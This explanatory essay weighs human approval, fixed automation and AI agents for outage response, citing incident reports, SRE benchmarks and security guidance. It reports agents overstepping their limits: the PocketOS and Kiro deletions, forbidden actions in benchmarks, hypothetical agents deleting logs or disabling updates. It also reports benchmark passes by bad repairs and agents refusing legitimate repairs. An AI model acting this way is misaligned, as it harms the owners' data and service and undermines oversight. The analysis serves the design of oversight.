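A limit of 100 deleted files a day restricts the harm the shop's agent can do, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent may delete any files without asking. There are three main answers to who should act first. A person could approve every action with serious consequences. Fixed rules could protect the system in the first moments and leave the recovery to people. Or AI agents could diagnose and repair faults themselves, within set limits.

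### People approve every consequential action

The best argument for letting people act first is that they can overrule automation that is making an outage worse, as engineers at AWS and Microsoft did. People can also use information that no program receives, such as a phone call from a neighbouring utility or a colleague's reminder that a technician is working on the fibre that day. And if an action goes badly wrong, an organisation can hold the person who approved it responsible.

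In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gives the main objection. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones they don't know how to automate. Operators therefore handle the hardest cases with the least practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. After years of only watching, the same operator may overshoot in both directions and can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

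People also struggle to keep their attention on a display when little happens on it. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not do so for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio took almost an hour and a half to notice that their alarm had failed.

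People also need time to understand a system's state before they can make good decisions about it. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. by a request for approval hasn't had that preparation.

The paper reviews studies mostly of factories and cockpits, and some of its findings apply less well to software. Small failures happen constantly in a large online service, so its engineers get more practice than the operators of a chemical plant where failures are rare. They keep that advantage only if they still handle the small failures. If five engineers share 100 incidents a year, each handles 20. If an agent takes over 64 of those incidents, each engineer is left with about seven that the agent couldn't solve.

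Training can replace some of the practice that operators lose to automation. Simulations can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead of set responses. She also suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

### Fixed rules act first

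Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for even a well-trained person to respond. Bainbridge argues that these failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, they shouldn't build the process.

The relays that protect power lines show how well fixed automation can work. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line. In a short circuit, the current jumps and the voltage drops, and the relay opens a switch that disconnects the line, typically within a fraction of a second and without identifying the cause. In Ohio in 2003, relays disconnected three lines that had touched trees, probably preventing serious damage to the equipment.

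On the morning of AWS's October 2025 outage, its automatic failover removed healthy capacity by following a rule that looks just as sensible: if a group of load balancers fails its health checks, send the traffic elsewhere. Engineers switched the failover off and, AWS reports, left it off for more than four and a half hours, until the service that starts new machines had recovered. They evidently judged it safer to have no automatic failover during that time. After the outage, AWS also switched off the programs that update DynamoDB's addresses, worldwide, until it could fix the defect in them.

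The relay has two advantages over the failover system. It measures the danger directly, whereas a health check measures whether a machine answers, which can depend on things unrelated to the machine's condition. A relay also acts on one line, while the failover system removed whole groups of load balancers.

Even so, a relay protects only its own line, not the whole grid. In the Ohio blackout, the relay on the Sammis–Star line responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. It disconnected the line, which started the fast part of the collapse. Fixed rules work best when they protect a single piece of equipment and are less reliable when many act at once on a shared system, as the disconnecting data centres and generators also showed.

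Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Bainbridge warns that operators may not see a trend until it is beyond control, and says automatic systems should fail obviously. In the hypothetical pool of 100 servers, a load balancer could remove 22 broken ones without shoppers noticing, and the next failure would then start a collapse. An alarm on the number of removed servers would alert operators much earlier.

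### AI agents diagnose and repair

A fixed rule covers only the situations its designers foresaw, and a person may be asleep when a fault occurs. An AI agent can start reading logs within seconds at any hour and can propose a remedy that nobody had written down. Diagnosis took Cloudflare's engineers over two hours in November 2025, and a year later it took Microsoft's over eight hours. An agent that reliably diagnosed faults in ten minutes would shorten such outages more than almost any other improvement.

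Researchers test AI agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. In most benchmarks, researchers put a fault into a copy of a working application, and the agent has to find or repair it. Benchmarks differ greatly in what counts as a success.

| Benchmark | Test | What counts as a repair |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 48 problems | Every service is running again |
| ITBench | 42 outage scenarios | The alert has cleared |
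| SREGym | 90 problems | The fault is gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena | 20 problems | Service recovers, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent has stayed within its permitted scope |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults per run | The agent fixes the fault before the benchmark removes it |

An agent can pass the easier tests with a bad repair. For example, it could clear an alert about a long queue by emptying the queue, even if it contained customers' orders. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best results on *SREGym* (2026) are 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair. Repair can score higher because some remedies, such as a restart, work even if the agent doesn't know the cause of the fault.

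*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test, with 20 faults built into three realistic applications: an online shop, a business-management program and a chat service made up of 45 smaller services. Agents have an hour for each fault and only narrow permissions, such as read-only access to measurements. After the repair, a program checks for three minutes whether new traffic gets through quickly and without errors. It also restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent hasn't damaged protected data or changed anything outside its task.

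The best of ten combinations of model and agent software passed 64.3% of the time. The failures include wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that broke something else. Some agents refused to work because their safeguards against hacking misclassified the repair as an attack. The researchers counted a refusal as a failure if it continued after three retries. The benchmark probably understates performance on everyday incidents, since its designers chose faults they expected to be difficult for leading models.

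Real outages often involve several faults at once, so Tian and colleagues tested agents under those conditions. They injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any moment. The agent received a growing list of alerts but no description of the problem. The benchmark called the agent every two minutes and gave it 110 seconds to act.

An agent earns a third of a point for linking a fault to the right alerts, another third for locating its cause, and the last third for repairing it. Attempting a forbidden operation halves the score for the whole run. The best of ten methods reached 41.3 out of 100. Agents often grouped the alerts correctly and sometimes found the cause, but they almost never finished a repair in time. (An agent that linked every fault to its alerts, located 24% of the causes and repaired nothing would score 41.3.)

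The low score on this test shows that agents which handle one labelled problem well can struggle when faults overlap, as happened in the AWS outage. It doesn't show that people would do better, because each fault lasts only four to twelve minutes, and Google's engineers, the fastest in the table of six incidents, needed 40 minutes to contain theirs.

### How often agents do harm

A failed repair can leave a system unchanged or make it worse, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Fu and colleagues collect several relevant figures. In the R2Act benchmark, between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In another experiment, coding agents with vague instructions took actions they weren't permitted to take in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

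In DBA-Bench, a set of 106 database problems, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4%, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. The method's failures include repairs that simply didn't work, so it didn't necessarily cause damage in the other 82%. Invalid actions may also be harmless. The figures are best read as evidence that a correct diagnosis doesn't reliably lead to a safe repair.

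Correct diagnoses can also lack support. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 754 recorded cases, agents named the cause with an accuracy of 0.76 but scored only 0.38 for completing the chain of evidence. On another benchmark, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Unsupported diagnoses matter most when a person has to approve the repair, because that person would check the evidence.

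An agent may also be unavailable during the outage it is supposed to repair. Most agents rely on an AI model that runs in the cloud. If the shop's agent and servers use the same cloud region, they can fail together. Similar circular dependencies delayed the repairs at Facebook and AWS.

### PocketOS and Amazon

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a software company. According to the founder, the deletion took nine seconds and was possible because the agent had a credential with much broader permissions than its task required.

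The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and stop it. A narrower credential would have prevented it without human monitoring, and backups the agent couldn't reach would have made it repairable. Requiring approval might also have worked, provided the software around the agent enforced the rule. The founder's account gives only one side, and the company has reason to stress the agent's behaviour over its own handling of credentials. But the data could only have been lost if both the agent and the credential handling went wrong.

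Amazon has disputed Financial Times reports linking its outages to AI tools. In December 2025, an AWS tool that helps customers track their spending was down for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error. It said that the access controls were misconfigured and that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. In March 2026, the newspaper linked outages on Amazon's shopping site to changes made with AI assistance. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

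The two accounts of the December outage don't really conflict, although Amazon sells Kiro and so has an interest in blaming the permissions rather than the tool. Kiro chose to delete the environment, and its permissions allowed it to. An engineer with the same permissions could have done so too, though most would probably hesitate before deleting something that customers were using. Either way, the remedy is much the same: narrower permissions, and a second person's review before a destructive change.

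### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved.

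The guidance says that unreliable AI increases the risk of cascading failure because actions are more tightly coupled. It also warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It calls for safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person can intervene. If the AI's performance drops below a threshold, the system should return to conventional automation or manual control.

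That fallback works only if people can still run the equipment by hand. CISA shares Bainbridge's concern that heavy reliance on automation erodes this skill, and recommends training staff to check AI output against voltage readings, temperature sensors or their own senses. It also prefers designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back in. An AI connected this way can recommend replacing a generator part, but it can't switch the generator off.

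Six agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) followed with guidance on AI agents in general on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It requires human approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

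In one hypothetical scenario, a user asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, although the user had no authority to delete logs. In another, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible switches off security updates because they cause restarts. Neither agent malfunctions in the ordinary sense, so a test for crashes or errors would not detect either problem.

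The guidance recommends sorting actions by their impact, their likelihood and how easy they are to reverse. It suggests requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. Agreement among agents is weaker protection if they run on similar models, because such models often make the same mistakes. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate again told organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

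### Does approval fit the time available?

The Five Eyes guidance states that agents "can outpace human monitoring capability". Whether people can still approve each important action depends on how many approval requests they get and how fast the fault spreads.

Most steps in a diagnosis only read logs or measurements, so having a person approve only the steps that change something would take much less time than having them approve every step. Agents in the *Incident-Arena* tests took 68 steps on average. If each approval took a minute, approving every step would take 68 minutes, longer than the hour allowed for the whole repair. If five of the steps changed something, approving only those would take five minutes.

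Here is what those five minutes cost at different speeds, using the doubling formula for spreading faults:

| Affected machines double every | Growth during five minutes of approval |
|---|---|
| hour | 6% |
| 10 minutes | 41% |
| minute | 32 times |
| 8.5 seconds (the Slammer worm) | every vulnerable machine, in practice |

Waiting for approval does little harm in the first two rows, but in the last row approval would come too late. There was ample time for it during the recovery phase of every outage in the table of six incidents. AWS's engineers, for example, took hours to switch off the failover, so another minute for a second opinion would hardly have mattered. In Spain, the collapse took 27 seconds, too little time for anyone to answer a request for approval.

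Approval within five minutes also requires an approver who is awake and already understands the situation. If that person needs 20 minutes to catch up, a fault that doubles every ten minutes will affect four times as many machines before the repair starts. The approver can answer sooner by accepting the agent's judgment without checking it, but then approval delays the repair without adding protection.

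The same thing can happen when requests are too frequent. Suppose an agent sends 50 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful. The approver sees a harmful one every ten days, after hundreds of harmless ones, and will probably not read it carefully. If the agent sent requests only for actions that are hard to undo, the approver could more easily take each one seriously.

The contents of the request also matter. Bainbridge points out that when a computer uses more information and works faster than a person, the person can't check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. The shop's manager has a fair chance of refusing if the request shows the measured free space and warns that nobody can restore the files. A request that reads "the disk is full, so I will delete old files" just passes on the false diagnosis.

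In another part of the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer the problem to a person when a situation is uncertain. This is harder to apply in an emergency, because almost every outage is uncertain at first and a stopped agent leaves the fault to spread. Stopping is safe for an agent that approves invoices, but not always for one that is holding back traffic from an overloaded service.

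People can avoid much of this difficulty by approving an action before the emergency. The shop's managers could agree in advance that the agent may restart payment servers one at a time, and the agent could then do so at three on Saturday morning without waiting for approval. This fits the guidance, which lets people decide which actions need approval. Knight Capital had not agreed in advance when to disconnect its trading program.

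### Dividing decisions by speed and reversibility

Whether an agent should act or wait depends on the cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake. Suppose an outage costs an online shop £1,000 an hour and an engineer will need two hours to end it. An agent has a 60% chance of ending it at once and saving £2,000, so acting saves £1,200 on average before counting any harm the agent does. If it also has a 5% chance of doing harm, acting is better on average only if that harm would cost less than £24,000.

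The agent should act if the harm is an unnecessary restart that costs £500 in lost sales, because this reduces the average benefit by only £25. If the harm is the loss of the order database, worth £100,000, the expected cost rises to £5,000 and the agent should wait. Acting would then be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the database were below 1.2%. An agent with a 1.2% chance of losing it in each trial would still have about a 5% chance of completing 250 trials without a loss. The shop would therefore need at least 250 clean trials, far more than twenty benchmark problems, before it could be fairly confident that the agent's rate was below 1.2%.

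The following division seems to fit the evidence best. A decision is "fast" here if waiting for a person would allow serious harm.

| Kind of decision | Who should act first | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and reversible, within seconds | Fixed rules, with a limit on their combined effect | Disconnecting a power line, refusing unimportant requests, pausing trading |
| Fast and reversible, within minutes | Fixed rules, or an agent choosing from a short list of actions that people have approved and tested | Restarting one server, stopping a rollout |
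| Fast and irreversible | A fixed rule that takes a reversible action first, to give people time | Holding a payment, moving files to a holding area |
| Slow | A person decides, and an agent gathers evidence and suggests remedies | Restoring a database, reconnecting a region |

Agents are too slow for the first row. An agent that needs 68 steps at ten seconds each takes more than 11 minutes, while a relay acts in a fraction of a second. Agents can also do damage much faster than they can repair it, because a single command can be enough to delete a database, as happened at PocketOS in nine seconds.

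In the third row, the aim is to gain time for a decision that would otherwise have to be made quickly. If the shop suspects that a program is sending fraudulent refunds, it can hold the refunds for an hour without deciding whether they are genuine. Delay doesn't help when every option, including doing nothing, may cause permanent harm, as when a reactor loses cooling or a grid loses balance. For such cases, people have to choose the response in advance, test it and build it into fixed automation, or follow Bainbridge's advice and not build the system.

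When a decision can wait, people have time to use what only they know, and an agent can save them hours of searching through logs. It helps if the engineer, at least sometimes, forms a view before reading the agent's diagnosis. This takes a little longer, but it keeps the engineer in practice and makes a wrong diagnosis easier to notice, because the engineer has already looked at the evidence.

Operators have to look at an action's effects to judge whether it can be undone, because the command's name can mislead them. Rolling a program back to an earlier version is usually easy to undo, but at Knight Capital, reinstalling the newer version would not have cancelled the trades made after the rollback.
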